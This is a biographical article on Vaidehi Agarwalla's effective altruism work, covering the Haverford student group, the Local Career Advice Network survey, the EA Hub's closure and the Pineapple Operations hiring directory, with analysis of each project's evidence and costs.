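# Vaidehi Agarwalla: career in effective altruism community building and operations

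## From Singapore and Haverford College to effective altruism

Vaidehi Agarwalla is a community builder, product manager and writer in the effective altruism (EA) movement. She started in a student group at Haverford College in Pennsylvania. She later worked on surveys about careers, managed product for the EA Hub (a website of shared resources for the movement) and led product at Momentum, which makes software for fundraisers. She also founded Pineapple Operations, a directory of candidates for operations jobs. In October 2026, her profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, read "currently exploring new projects".

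People in effective altruism use evidence and careful reasoning to try to find the most effective ways to help others, and then try to act on them. *Find the best ways to help others*, on the movement's website, describes effective altruism as both a research project and a global movement. Much of the case for it rests on the claim that some charities do far more good than others. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, a longer introduction on the same site, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If so, people have a reason to compare causes before donating or choosing a job.

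Community building means bringing people into the effective altruism movement and supporting them once they join. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does this by running conferences and the Effective Altruism Forum, and by supporting hundreds of local groups in cities and universities. Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running, such as hiring, finance, logistics and administration. Agarwalla has done both, and has put much of her effort into guides and tools for others who do this work.

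### Education

Agarwalla grew up in Singapore and attended Haverford College, a small liberal arts college in the United States. Her Forum profile lists a BA in sociology with a focus on social movements, while Momentum's staff page lists sociology and statistics. In an older version of the profile, she mentions social movement theory and structural functionalism, which explains institutions by the part they play in holding a society together. She later applied this training to EA in a series of Forum posts titled *Towards A Sociological Model of EA Movement Building*.

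The Momentum page also mentions an internship with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, and a background in marketing, operations and recruiting.

### First contact with effective altruism

Vaidehi Agarwalla's fullest account of how she came to effective altruism is her March 2021 essay, *What drew me to EA*. She begins with her childhood, when she saw the contrast between Singapore and India and, at first hand, how inefficient many charities were. Because her own life was good and many other people's lives were not, it seemed natural to her that people should spend most of their resources on fixing that, as effectively as possible. Until her early teens she wanted to be a homicide detective, but her mother pointed out that she could help far more people through nonprofit work in India.

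Agarwalla felt relief when she discovered EA, though newcomers often describe feeling guilty or overwhelmed at how little they have done. She had come across GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends those where a donation does the most good. Through it she found development economics, a field of people already working on the problem that bothered her. GiveWell's page about its own mistakes particularly impressed her, because she could not see why a charity would publish its errors unless the people running it wanted to do better.

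Agarwalla began to take her career prospects more seriously because of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers with high social impact. In her first year at college, she had kept to what she calls the academic bubble and avoided networking and job applications. She wanted to do something good but had no strong direction. The nonprofit's advice gave her a ready-made framework for comparing causes and career paths.

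Advocates of EA often present the huge differences between charities as an exciting opportunity, but Agarwalla wrote that this framing did little to motivate her: "a little better is still better." She added that she did not care whether a problem was difficult, provided it was important enough. People in EA usually consider tractability when ranking causes, because effort spent on an intractable problem helps fewer people. Her remark is in tension with that practice and with her own wish, stated in the same paragraph, to help as many beings as she can. She was probably describing what motivates her, and would still take the better opportunity when choosing what to do, since she called it a "no-brainer" to pursue good opportunities.

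At first, Agarwalla liked the ideas of effective altruism but did not want to join the community. She found her first EA conference "a little intimidating and alienating". It seemed to be for Ivy League graduates with exciting job prospects, or for geniuses who made clever remarks to well-known philosophers, and she wondered why the organisers had accepted her. She spent much of the time in talks, listening to other people ask questions. The good parts came at mealtimes. An operations staff member at the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets, asked her to lunch, and she had dinner with a handful of strangers, one of whom became a friend. Afterwards she took guidance from EA as she might from an insightful book, without belonging to a community.

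At her second conference, she skipped the events and spent the day talking to people, many of whom shared her concerns. She left feeling that this was her community and that contributing to it was worth her time. She thinks that without that day she would probably have built up her career and later worked for or donated to effective charities in global health. She acknowledges that this path might have been more effective, though lonelier.

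This is one person's memory, some years after the first conference, and people who leave after a bad one rarely write essays about it. The two conferences are also hard to compare, because she was no longer a newcomer at the second and the crowd may have been different. Still, she describes a concrete change that organisers could use. She went from watching the community at the first conference to talking with people in it at the second.

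The first conference also affected Agarwalla's views on causes. In a footnote, she describes an early aversion to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. She had come to associate longtermist causes with the version of EA in which she felt she had no place. She thought that if she were smarter, she would grasp the ideas intuitively and see that longtermism was correct, a thought she now flatly rejects. Her point is that for a long time her opinion of the argument had followed from her feelings about the people who made it. She did not properly work through her views on future people and on person-affecting views until she had been fairly closely involved for more than two years. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so adding happy people to the world is not in itself an improvement.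 Whether one accepts such a view greatly affects how much weight one should give the far future. Agarwalla does not say in the essay what she concluded.

Her dates for first getting involved in EA differ by a year. In the essay, she dates her first interactions with EA to 2018, but in an August 2025 post in *Vaidehi Agarwalla's Quick takes* (2019), a running thread of short, informal pieces, she wrote that she "first joined in 2017". She may have meant the student group in one case and the wider community in the other. The essay was written closer to the events.

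### Haverford's group and the Peter Singer talk

Haverford's effective altruism group existed before Agarwalla arrived. According to Haverford College's *CLUB LIFE*, Arjun Khandelwal started Haverford Effective Altruism in spring 2015, after going to events at a similar club at the University of Pennsylvania. Early guests included speakers from 80,000 Hours and a Boston couple who gave half their income to charity. The club met informally on Monday nights and planned to bring the philosopher Peter Singer to campus.

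Singer spoke at Haverford on 15 September 2016. *Peter Singer, Effective Altruism Proponent, Speaks at Haverford*, in the student newspaper, the Haverford Clerk, names Khandelwal and Maria-Veronica Rojas as the club's co-presidents at the time, and they wrote that they had brought him. Agarwalla later drew a lesson from the visit in *A Guide to Early Stage EA Group-Building at Liberal Arts Colleges*, which she posted to the Forum on 2 July 2019.

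About 30% of the student body attended the talk. Singer asked for a $10,000 fee and donated it, letting the audience vote between two charities that GiveWell recommended. But his views on disability dominated the question session and the campus argument that followed, and according to the guide, this hurt the club's image for two years or more. Agarwalla advises other groups to be extremely careful about hosting speakers who could be controversial, though she allows that the talk may have done more good than harm. A student from nearby Swarthmore College started an EA club there after attending, but it never really took off.

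The two-year figure is the organisers' impression. The guide also treats the disability dispute as a distraction from EA, but reporting at the time included criticism of EA itself. Students told the Haverford Clerk that effective altruists paid too little attention to systemic problems such as the global wealth gap. Faculty criticised it too. Swarthmore College's *Peter Singer on Effective Altruism and Ethics (at Haverford)* lists a talk for the next day's panel called "Effective Altruism, Ineffective Imagination?" by the director of Haverford's Center for Peace and Global Citizenship. According to the guide, the centre had helped pay Singer's fee. With a less divisive speaker, the club would have avoided the dispute over disability, but probably not the disagreement about EA.

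### The 2019 guide to small groups

Agarwalla wrote the guide from her own experience and that of earlier Haverford organisers, with help from organisers at two Ohio colleges, Oberlin and Wooster. She thought liberal arts colleges were promising places for a group because they attract students who want to make a difference and who can change subject more easily than they could at a large university. Her main goal for a group was to shift students towards high-impact careers, and raising awareness of effective charities was a lower priority.

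She named three obstacles. Few people in a small student body have already heard of EA, so a new club starts with almost nobody. Students at these colleges are already overcommitted, and clubs compete for their evenings. Finally, she wrote that the left-wing student culture on many of these campuses puts domestic issues ahead of international ones and is sometimes critical of EA's methods. In the 2021 essay, Agarwalla similarly recalls her disappointment at how little her American college discussed the developing world.

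The guide's best tool against the shortage of interested people is a game that takes about three minutes. An organiser at a table hands a passing student a dollar bill and short descriptions of four charities. The student picks one and pins the dollar to a board under that charity's name. The organiser then gives a brief pitch for EA and asks the student to join the mailing list. At Wooster, about 150 of roughly 350 students signed up this way, compared with about 30 for an average club. Signing up is a small commitment, however, and Wooster's weekly discussion meetings in autumn 2018 drew an average of 12 students. According to the guide, those meetings made people feel part of a group but did little to deepen their understanding of EA.

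Agarwalla recommended having coffee with each new contact within a few days, for about half an hour, and preferred to have two organisers present so that the newcomer would hear more than one perspective and not mistake the invitation for a date. By contrast, a five-minute pitch to philosophy classes at Oberlin won over hardly anyone.

The Haverford club's main programme was a six-week career fellowship, which it ran with the college's careers office. The office paid for books and snacks and emailed students who had shown relevant interests. The club aimed the course at first- and second-year students, who had more free time and less settled plans. Besides 80,000 Hours' material, the course spent a good deal of time on networking and finding a summer internship, both of which Agarwalla had avoided in her own first year. About 30% to 50% of participants were international students. She thought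 they were more likely to care about global problems and keener on careers advice in an unfamiliar country.

About half of those who started the fellowship completed it, which meant attending more than two thirds of the sessions. Agarwalla was content with that because she thought the students who stayed were the most likely to become deeply involved. Her argument is reasonable, but the guide has no figures on what the fellows did afterwards, although the fellowship's purpose was to get them to change careers. She thought the format was worth taking elsewhere. As Community Director of EA Philadelphia, the city's local group, Agarwalla (2020) drafted a letter offering Drexel University a one-day career workshop and said that Haverford had run it with the careers office for the past three years.

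Much of the remaining advice is about keeping a group going. A group should have at least two organisers so that it can withstand a setback. Anyone left to organise alone should ask people on the mailing list for help with particular events, as Agarwalla did when she ran a career fellowship by herself. She told organisers to drop activities that demoralise them. When few people came to Haverford's discussion meetings, the club opened its planning meetings to everyone on the list, holding a discussion if others came and otherwise getting on with the planning. Coffees and one or two events a semester are enough to keep a club going, and she thought growing a club from that state was much easier than rebuilding one from scratch. She also asked organisers to keep records of what failed.

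Organisers at other small colleges have since met the same difficulties. Middlebury EA's *Three Organizers Walk Into a Liberal Arts College* describes reading groups and fellowships at the Vermont college where attendance starts high and falls to about two people. Middlebury had three organisers in three different class years, more than the guide calls for, but the bigger team had not solved the problem of busy students. Setting up a table and making a small request worked there too. About 80 students signed giving pledges, nearly all of them trial pledges of between 1% and 10% of income.

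Haverford's own group seems not to have lasted. In August 2026 Hazem, an organiser at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote on the Forum about trying and failing to find people to start EA groups at Haverford, Drexel, Bryn Mawr and Swarthmore.

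## Career surveys, the EA Hub and events in Asia

In July 2019, just over three weeks after posting the Haverford guide, Agarwalla and a Forum user called DirectedEvolution asked for people to test EA Pen Pals, a correspondence scheme for the movement. Agarwalla's list of Forum posts has no later entry for the scheme, so it may not have got far beyond testing. After the pandemic moved events online, she tried something similar with weekly socials that paired people from different countries for games and conversation. She advertised them in *What virtual events are you hosting*, a Forum thread for online gatherings that any reader could join (Linch, 2020).

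In April 2020 she also posted a case study of volunteer research and management at ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on how to feed people after a global catastrophe. She later wrote a step-by-step guide to running independent projects and an essay on two ways of volunteering, sprinting and marathoning. The subject was relevant to her own work because volunteers ran both of her largest projects of these years.

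### The Local Career Advice Network

In summer 2019 Agarwalla interviewed 20 people who were very committed to EA but struggling to change careers, often without much contact with a local group. She concluded that they needed steady support, connections and guidance. That October she founded the Local Career Advice Network, a volunteer project for EA group organisers. In *Local Career Advice Network Plan*, Agarwalla (2020) counted about ten active members and more than 60 organisers on a mailing list.

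Most EA career advice at the time was for people in the United States and Britain. Agarwalla explained in a Forum comment that organisers often advised people outside 80,000 Hours' target audience, including older people, people in other countries and people interested in different causes. Many of them could not move because of family, visas or weak English. The network held monthly calls, introduced organisers working on similar projects and helped EA Israel produce a guide to career consultations.

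After talking to about 20 organisers, the team expected the main obstacles outside the US and Britain to be a shortage of promising jobs nearby and difficulty moving to where the jobs were. A community builder at another organisation suggested another explanation, that members of groups there were less talented or promising than members elsewhere. If that was right, better information about local jobs would not help much. The team wanted a survey that would not push organisers towards either explanation.

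The Local Career Advice Network (2020) opened the survey in February and asked for responses by 1 March. Respondents first evaluated their own career events, which got them thinking about concrete cases. They then wrote down every obstacle they could think of that their members faced. Only after that did they see the team's framework, which sorted obstacles into three categories:

- **Internal factors**, such as innate ability or uncertainty about which path to take.
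- **Situational factors**, such as money, health and freedom to move.
- **Career capital**, meaning the skills, experience, credentials and connections that a path requires.

Respondents assigned each obstacle to as many factors as they liked, and rated how common it was and how hard it was to overcome. Most took 30 to 60 minutes. The team had considered interviews, which would have been more accurate, but two volunteers with full-time jobs could not have interviewed many groups.

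Twenty-seven organisers in 15 countries replied. The project was about neglected regions, but few respondents were in them. Fifteen were in Europe, including four in Britain, while two were in Asia and none in Africa or South America.

### What organisers said about their own work

The team published the results in two parts, nearly two years apart. The first, the Local Career Advice Network's *Exploratory Careers Landscape Survey 2020*, came out in January 2021 and covered the organisers themselves. Career advice was a main or secondary focus for 60% of them. Of the 11 who gave it little or no priority, six said they lacked the knowledge or competence, which suggests that training might have led them to give it more priority. Among paid organisers, 87.5% made career advice a main or secondary focus, compared with 45% of volunteers.

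Organisers' answers differed sharply by region. Outside the US and Britain, 72% disagreed that existing career advice was adequate for their members, compared with 42% in those two countries, and 80% wanted much better local advice, compared with 28%. Sixteen of the 18 organisers elsewhere said that the supply of good jobs in their region limited the advice they could give, while six of the seven in the US and Britain said that it helped them. Because the US and British group had only seven people, one different answer would change its percentages by 14 points, but the gap on jobs is too wide for one or two people to explain.

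About 77% of respondents found 80,000 Hours' general advice useful to most of their members, though only 51% said the same of its other advice and its advising service. Two complained that its material could intimidate people or make them feel bad about themselves. Organisers rated one-to-one career conversations as their most useful activity, ahead of workshops, which drew more people. They often did not know whether the conversations or workshops had changed anyone's plans, because they had not followed up.

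### What held members back

The team published the second part in December 2022 as a draft that it might otherwise have left unpublished for some time. The Local Career Advice Network named freedom of movement, information, motivation and personal uncertainty as the biggest obstacles for members. No category stood out, with situational factors making up 38% of the obstacles, internal factors 35% and career capital 24%.

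Four organisers attributed personal uncertainty to low confidence. Some members froze under pressure to do the "most" good, and others thought they could not have an effective career outside the jobs 80,000 Hours recommended. Six organisers reported a lack of local EA jobs. One could not find suitable academic supervisors in their country for work on AI safety.

The order of the obstacles depends heavily on how the team sorted the answers. Respondents had often given an obstacle several labels, and the team kept only the one that seemed dominant. The team added motivation and information, two of the top four categories, after respondents had answered. Respondents had put only four of the obstacles later counted under "skills" in that category themselves. In the preliminary analysis of April 2020, Agarwalla had ranked personal uncertainty and uncertainty about paths first, followed by local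 jobs and freedom of movement. The number of national organisers also differs, from nine in the first write-up to 11 in the second. The survey is decent evidence that many groups have these problems, but weak evidence about which problem is the largest.

The evidence on talent is mixed. Innate talent was among the least common obstacles in the preliminary analysis, which counts against the rival explanation. But when asked what limited their own advice, about half of the organisers named the talent of the people they were advising. Organisers may also be reluctant to call their own members untalented.

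The survey was answered by organisers, not members. The team suspected that organisers had under-reported health problems because members kept quiet about them, and compared the results with the 2020 EA Survey, which asked people directly what limited their impact. Finances came first in that survey with 89 answers, while mental health had 28 and job opportunities 27. The team thought those respondents might have had donations in mind more than careers, which is plausible, but the comparison also suggests that organisers saw only some of what held people back. The team also found a flaw in its wording. The framework referred to "priority paths", 80,000 Hours' term for its top recommendations, and the team never asked organisers what they meant by a successful career change. Organisers who had those very competitive jobs in mind would have reported more obstacles.

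### The workshop and after

Agarwalla's April 2020 plan included an eight-week "bootcamp" for 10 to 12 people changing careers, but the survey mainly led to a workshop that trained organisers to hold one-to-one career conversations. The workshop matched the findings, since organisers valued these conversations most and many felt unqualified to give advice. In October 2020 Agarwalla wrote that the network had recently completed the pilot. The team later reported "positive results" without figures, so it is hard to tell whether the organisers gave better advice afterwards.

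The Local Career Advice Network (LCAN) ran only from 2019 to 2020, according to its page *What was LCAN?* on Agarwalla's own site. Agarwalla kept working on the confidence problem, and in August 2021 she raised the idea of an EA career coach. She guessed that between 300 and 1,000 people in the movement were less confident or ambitious than they could be, but was unsure whether they would pay for coaching or whether it would help their careers much.

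### The cost of applying for jobs

In July 2021 Agarwalla estimated how many hours people spent each year applying for EA jobs. She built the model in Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. She drew on her experience as a recruiter and applicant and on interviews with staff at some EA organisations. Her 90% range was 14,000 to 100,000 hours, which is roughly the work of 7 to 51 full-time employees at about 2,000 hours a year each. She thought a small share of candidates spent three to ten times as long as the typical one, and expected the total to grow by at least 5% to 10% a year.

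She also estimated the monetary value of the unpaid hours, which drew most of the objections. Linch thought her figure of $20 to $30 an hour was too low, since many applicants could hold well-paid professional jobs in the US, and pointed out that many EA organisations paid for work trials. Agarwalla raised the hourly figure, which gave a total of $320,000 to $3.2 million. On work trials, she replied that she had already counted a quarter of the hours as paid in the model.

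Josh Jacobson, who had applied to between 10 and 15 EA organisations, thought 75% was "much too low" for the share of application time that went unpaid. Agarwalla recalculated, assuming that employers paid for half the time in the middle rounds and all of the work trial, and got about 60%, which was even further from Jacobson's view. Aaron Gertler explained that Jacobson probably meant something like 90%. He added that employers had paid for about 30 of the 80 hours he himself spent applying, or 80 of 130 if he counted a long trial at CEA. He suggested that averaging his experience with Jacobson's might give 75% again.

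The argument over pay did not affect the estimate of hours, because paying applicants shifts the burden to employers without reducing the time spent. Gertler's other point does affect the total. Roughly a third of the about 200 applicants for one job showed no connection to EA, so their hours were a loss to them but hardly to the movement. The top of Agarwalla's range is seven times the bottom, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, in the tens of thousands of hours a year.

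### The EA Hub

The Local Effective Altruism Network, which supported EA groups, started the EA Hub in 2015 with personal profiles, maps of groups, a donation registry and an early wiki. A new team relaunched the site in 2019 with new code. Agarwalla, Victor Yunenko and Sebastian Becker took over leadership in autumn 2020, and Agarwalla's 2021 profile gives her title as product manager. Rethink Charity was the fiscal sponsor, but the team ran the Hub independently.

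The EA Hub's main service was a directory that people could search by interests and experience to find collaborators, mentors or job candidates. In January 2021 Agarwalla described plans to improve the directory and perhaps add one-to-one matching and a board of opportunities. She hoped these services would help the community leave Facebook, where she thought discussion was poor and useful knowledge disappeared. Neel Nanda replied that he doubted people would follow, because every new site was one more place to check. That June Agarwalla set out the year's plans in a post with Yunenko, Becker and a colleague who posted as AnnieAB.

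The number of Hub profiles nearly doubled in 2021, to about 3,200, and more than 700 of the new ones came from people at EA conferences. Five or six volunteers regularly helped the core team. The leaders wanted to run the Hub professionally, but that summer the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants for building the movement, declined to fund them, mainly because CEA expected to add similar features to the Forum.

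In February 2022 the EA Hub team stopped developing new features and announced that it would eventually close the site. Its leaders reasoned that one platform was better than two, because a directory becomes more useful as more people join, and that CEA had more money and staff. Ben West of CEA called the difficulty a "cold start problem": nobody joins a site for meeting people until other people are there. The Forum, by contrast, already had readers. Nanda had made a similar point from the user's side a year earlier.

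A user named Ula made the strongest case against closing the Hub. Ula could search it for, say, an editor in the UK time zone who was open to job offers, and knew of no other open database that allowed this. Other organisations held large lists of people but could not share them under data protection law. Ula wanted CEA to take over the Hub instead of slowly building a replacement, and noted that CEA had not committed to the specific features the Hub's team had in mind. A developer replied that the two sites used different programming languages and databases, so moving the code would be harder than rewriting it from scratch. Another user found the Hub friendlier and the Forum intimidating.

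Ula guessed that a replacement might take two years, but it took nearly two and a half. The Forum launched its People Directory in July 2024, and on 1 September Agarwalla and Becker (2024) announced in *The EA Hub is retiring* that the Hub would close on 6 October. They wrote that the Forum now had better resources and more visitors, and that the Hub's core team had moved on to other projects.

The team's decision to delete all the data drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter suggested a tick box that would let users send their profiles to the Forum. Another, posting from an alternative account, thought that deleting information people had spent time entering would make them less willing to contribute to the next project. The EA Hub team replied that it could transfer profiles only with each user's active consent, that few people would give it, and that most of the profiles were out of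 date. These are fair reasons for a small volunteer team, but they do not address the complaint about trust, which an optional export might have resolved even if hardly anyone had used it.

### Funnels and networks

While working on the Hub, Agarwalla also wrote about how people become involved in EA. *The funnel or the individual*, from January 2021, compares two approaches. The first is CEA's funnel model, which follows people through stages of involvement. She had traced this model to corporate sales in a glossary posted a month earlier. The second is to start with a person and ask what would help them, even if they never reach the last stage.

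She applied the contrast to CEA in June 2023. She thought CEA had always tried to be both a community organisation and a recruiter of talent, and that this had "not worked out well". A community organisation supports every group and answers to its members, as a local church might. A recruiter looks for the most able people and needs an air of prestige to attract them. She accepted that the two aims often reinforce each other, but thought combining them took careful communication, which the movement had rarely had the capacity for.

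The commenter zchuang replied that people who come for the community can become the talent, citing their own grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme for ambitious individuals, which they doubted they would have won without EA. This is a good example of the overlap Agarwalla had already acknowledged, but it is less useful to an organisation choosing between another local group and another event for its most promising members.

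In February 2022, ten days before the Hub's announcement, she published *Ideas from network science about EA community building*. Network science studies how patterns of connection affect what a group can do. Her glossary had already distinguished a community, whose members share values or norms, from a network, whose members may be only loosely connected, and had included building links with people and organisations outside EA. After an EA Global conference in 2021, she guessed that in-person meetings mattered most for newcomers and people with few connections. In her profile she recommends adding randomness to conferences, presumably so that people meet someone outside their usual circle.

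### Consulting, conferences and Asia

In August 2021, Agarwalla, who had worked in consulting, published three posts about management consulting within a week. Jakob and a user called Peter4444 co-wrote all three, and Jona also co-wrote the second. The posts cover, in order, whether and how to enter the field, how to do good and build career capital while there, and where to go afterwards.

By 2020 Agarwalla was an organiser in Singapore's EA group. In May 2022 she posted a call, co-written with Anubhuti Jain, Agru, Dion and isaakfreeman, for people to help run EAGxIndia, EAGxSingapore, EAGxBerkeley and Future Forum. EAGx conferences are regional EA conferences run by local organisers. The call is evidence that she helped recruit organisers for the Indian and Singaporean conferences, but not that she ran either one. In December 2022 she posted a thread of observations on community building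 in Asia. Her later profile says that she advises community builders there while living in the Bay Area.

In December 2020 Agarwalla wrote that in more than two years of community building she had found many neglected opportunities, especially in career advice beyond 80,000 Hours' scope, but none 100 times better than the next best option. In reply, Brian Tan of EA Philippines offered introductory fellowships as a counterexample. His group's eight-week course had 31 sign-ups and 15 graduates, about the same completion rate as Haverford's career fellowship. One graduate became president of a student chapter, two pledged to give through Giving What We Can, and three began volunteering for the group. These are good results for one course, but they fall far short of showing a hundredfold difference, and some of these people might have become involved anyway.

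Groups in Asia and elsewhere also lose people they have trained. In July 2021 Agarwalla noted that brain drain was common in EA groups and pointed to a scheme from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that trains more people in the home country so that some can leave without causing a shortage. But in her survey, difficulty moving abroad was one of the main obstacles to a high-impact career. Helping members move is good for them, but their local group may lose an organiser.

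## Pineapple Operations: a hiring directory for operations staff

In October 2022, less than eight months after the EA Hub's team stopped adding features, Agarwalla and Alexandra Malikova relaunched Pineapple Operations, a directory with a narrower purpose than the Hub's. People who wanted operations jobs in EA could list themselves there, and employers could search the list for candidates.

Agarwalla's Forum profile still listed her as "Founder @ Pineapple Ops" in May 2026, but the project is older than the version she led. When Agarwalla and Malikova (2022) announced the relaunch in *Pineapple Operations is expanding to include all operations talent (Oct '22 Update)*, they credited Holly Morgan and other former team members with founding the project and developing its earlier versions. Morgan named four people who had worked on it with her (Ronja Krischke, Jennifer Waldmann, Laura Pomarius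 and Alimi Salifou), and Agarwalla was not among them. Agarwalla may have meant that she founded the relaunched version, but it is more accurate to call her one of its two leaders.

### Holly Morgan's service for finding assistants

Morgan had been organising in the movement since 2010, when she co-founded the group that became EA Oxford, and she was on CEA's founding team in 2011. According to the EA Forum's *Pineapple Operations* topic page, the project began as a free service that helped people doing longtermist work find personal and executive assistants. A personal assistant usually works remotely for 5 to 10 hours a week per client, mostly on private errands such as booking flights. An executive assistant usually works full-time on site and helps manage someone's professional life.

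According to *To PA or not to PA?*, which a Forum user called eirine posted in April 2022, at least 92 people had asked Morgan to help them find an assistant over the previous four months. Most wanted about five hours a week. If all 92 did, the requests came to 460 hours a week, or between 11 and 12 full-time jobs. The post does not give the number who went on to hire anyone.

People who wanted to work as assistants could join a public directory or fill in a private form, which the team consulted when a client asked for help.

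### Whether an assistant is worth the money

The April post, written by people who had worked as assistants to seven clients and helped seven others keep to their commitments, estimates that a good full-time assistant makes a client roughly 10% to 100% more productive. The average starting salary in five public advertisements was £50,600. A 10% gain covers that salary only if a year of the client's work is worth more than about £500,000, while a 100% gain covers it if the work is worth £50,600. The range is therefore too wide for a typical client to use in deciding whether to hire.

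One commenter who had had an executive assistant gave much the same range. The commenter thought saving time on email and scheduling was only a small part of the benefit. An assistant also did work that would otherwise not get done, made it easier to say no, and removed the worry about missing an important message. The value of extra work might be more than proportional to the hours it takes, since the most widely read books get far more readers than slightly worse ones. But some of the highest-performing people the commenter knew had no assistant, and hiring one takes time at first and creates ongoing responsibilities.

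Other estimates were more modest. A research assistant to the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that they had freed 10% to 33% of Ord's time and added 5% to 25% to the impact of his book. Tanya Singh, executive assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thought she freed about an hour of his day. All these figures are guesses by assistants or by clients who liked having one, and they probably leave out people who regretted hiring an assistant.

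One objection to EA members working as assistants was that commercial agencies already supply assistants, so someone committed to EA might do more good in another role. The April post answered that clients find it easier to trust someone with private email and personal details if that person shares their values, and that a member already knows the movement's people and jargon. The post acknowledged that an outsider can learn the jargon fairly quickly, so trust is the better argument.

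Another commenter thought assistants to the most influential people could have far more impact than most high-status members of the movement, and that people overlooked the job because of its low status. That may be true of a few jobs, but most of Morgan's requests were for a few hours a week, and clients seem to have paid for most part-time help with their own money.

### The relaunched directory

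Agarwalla and Malikova opened the directory to all kinds of operations staff, and it had more than 100 candidates at the relaunch. They wanted to save employers and candidates time. A year earlier, Agarwalla had estimated how many hours people spent applying for EA jobs.

Candidates created public profiles by filling in a form. Employers browsed the profiles, contacted anyone who looked suitable and did their own checks. Agarwalla and Malikova removed spam but did not vet candidates. They thought vetting and personal matching could be very valuable, especially to small organisations, but lacked the capacity for either. This kept the directory easy to run but left employers with the most laborious part of hiring.

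By January 2023, candidates could also list themselves for marketing, communications and fundraising, which small EA organisations often treat as part of operations. About 12 people had done so. The team also published a list of fiscal sponsors, which handle legal and financial administration for new projects. Operations staff elsewhere had recommended the sponsors, but the team warned that it had not vetted the list.

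### Nine placements and what they cost

In their January 2023 update, Agarwalla and Malikova reported more than 180 candidates and at least nine placements in three months. That is about one placement for every 20 candidates, though some candidates had only recently joined. At least four more had strong leads or were in the late stages of an application.

The update first gave a cost of about $420 per placement. After a commenter asked how many full-time equivalents the nine jobs represented, the team checked and found that most were part-time. On 30 January it raised the figure to about $850. Agarwalla and Malikova did not give their total spending, but nine placements at $420 each come to about $3,800. Dividing that by $850 gives about 4.5, so the nine hires were probably equivalent to four or five full-time jobs.

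Agarwalla had already given several reasons to think $420 was too low. Some of the jobs were part-time, the figure left out her own unpaid time, which she guessed was about 20% of the billed hours, and employers would have hired some of the candidates anyway. She "wouldn't be surprised" if the adjusted cost was two to three times higher. That means $840 to $1,260, because she was adjusting the original $420, not the $850 that already includes the part-time correction.

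The part-time correction alone brought the cost to the bottom of her range. If nearly all the spending was on billed hours, adding 20% for her time gives about $1,020. The cost then stays within her range only if no more than about a fifth of the hires would have happened without Pineapple, and the real share could easily be higher. Five of the nine people hired had spent more than 100 hours on EA and three had spent between 20 and 100, so employers might have found some of them through friends or an ordinary advertisement. However, the cost included setting up the project, and the team expected it to fall.

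Malikova replied that the team had not recorded what counted as a placement, though it would now ask about this on its feedback form. Some of the candidates had been in closed hiring rounds, in which an employer approaches people without advertising the job. A few employers had also said they found and narrowed down candidates by searching the list. Malikova took this as a sign that Pineapple had made the introduction but was "not very certain", since it might apply to only a couple of the hires.

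One employer described such a hire in the comments. The employer and a colleague read the available profiles, sent a short task to several people, gave one a paid trial and then hired that person. This took much less time than an open hiring round. The employer had supported EA groups at CEA and already knew several people on the list, which must have made an unvetted directory easier to use.

A commenter from Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI, said $420 per placement would be "insanely good cost-effectiveness" if Pineapple significantly reduced the work of vetting, because Epoch spent about $8,000 on evaluations for each new hire. Pineapple did not evaluate candidates, so employers would still have to pay for tests, interviews and trials. Most of the $8,000 would therefore come on top of Pineapple's cost, and the directory would save Epoch money only if it allowed Epoch to evaluate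 far fewer people.

A placement would cost little compared with a year's salary, even at several times $850. The project was probably good value if even a few of the nine hires happened because of it, but the team did not have the records to work out how many did.

### Guides for assistants and operations staff

Pineapple also published a guide to assistants, *PAs in EA* (2022). Agarwalla posted it a couple of weeks after the relaunch, but Morgan was the main author, and Agarwalla told a reader that it was "all Holly + co's hard work". The guide covers what assistants do, what to pay them and how to hire one. It recommends checking references, having a call and then arranging a trial, usually paid. Clients in the movement commonly offered £20 to £40 an hour for part-time help. Rates at ordinary agencies were about $10 to $50 an hour, and the agency kept a share.

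Morgan also collected estimates of how long an assistant takes to become useful overall, counting the time the client spends training them. One assistant said about four months. The three clients said a few weeks, a couple of weeks and right away. Four people are too few to establish how long it takes, but the answer affects whether the job works as a stepping stone, which is how many people in EA see it. An assistant who needs four months and leaves after six has given the client little. The guide therefore recommends that assistants tell clients at the start how long they expect to stay. It also warns of burnout, because assistants serve others in a community that always wants to do more, and often depend on one person for recognition.

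Pineapple Operations' *Doing Ops in EA FAQ* (2022) covers most other operations jobs. Malikova and Agarwalla were the main authors, with significant contributions from a colleague who posts as ES. They noted that "administration" might be a better word for what people in EA call operations. Advertised salaries ranged from £35,000 to £75,000 in Britain, sometimes more, and from $70,000 to $170,000 in San Francisco and Boston.

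Much of the FAQ is about the drawbacks. Some operations teams worked ten or more hours a day, seven days a week, and the team knew of contractors whom employers had not treated well. Contractors sometimes accept one project after another in the hope of a permanent job. Malikova and Agarwalla thought most of the benefit came from the first project, since an employer who offers more work has already decided the person is competent.

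Their evidence was mainly quotations from operations staff. One anonymous employee briefly regretted joining an EA organisation because the work was the same as anywhere else, and another described a workplace where everything was an emergency and nobody could question an order. Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who led operations at CLR, worked about 40 hours a week and took about five weeks off a year. Applicants can use the quotations to find specific problems to ask about in an interview, but not to judge how common those problems are.

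Agarwalla described her experience as an operations manager at Momentum. She found the job isolating and lost motivation on repetitive tasks once she had learned them. She had thought of herself as an operations person because she got things done, but realised that her motivation was the feeling of "if not me, then who?" Before relaunching Pineapple, she left operations for product work, where she thought her performance went from a B to an A.

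### What operations staff complained about

In March 2023, Agarwalla and Dawn published *Some problems in operations at EA orgs*, notes from a brainstorm held eleven months earlier with operations staff from roughly 8 to 12 organisations. Participants listed problems in groups, then formed new groups to look for solutions to the main ones. They complained most about poor systems for keeping and sharing knowledge, unrealistic expectations, bad delegation and a lack of respect for their work. Many also felt excluded from their organisation's decisions.

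Complaints included translating emails for busier colleagues, refilling the coffee and not being invited to retreats. Being overqualified for tasks and a lack of respect were each mentioned three times, among the highest tallies. Agarwalla and Dawn warned that the tallies were estimates and that community-building organisations were overrepresented. The session was also meant to find faults, so it cannot show whether these jobs were worse than similar ones elsewhere.

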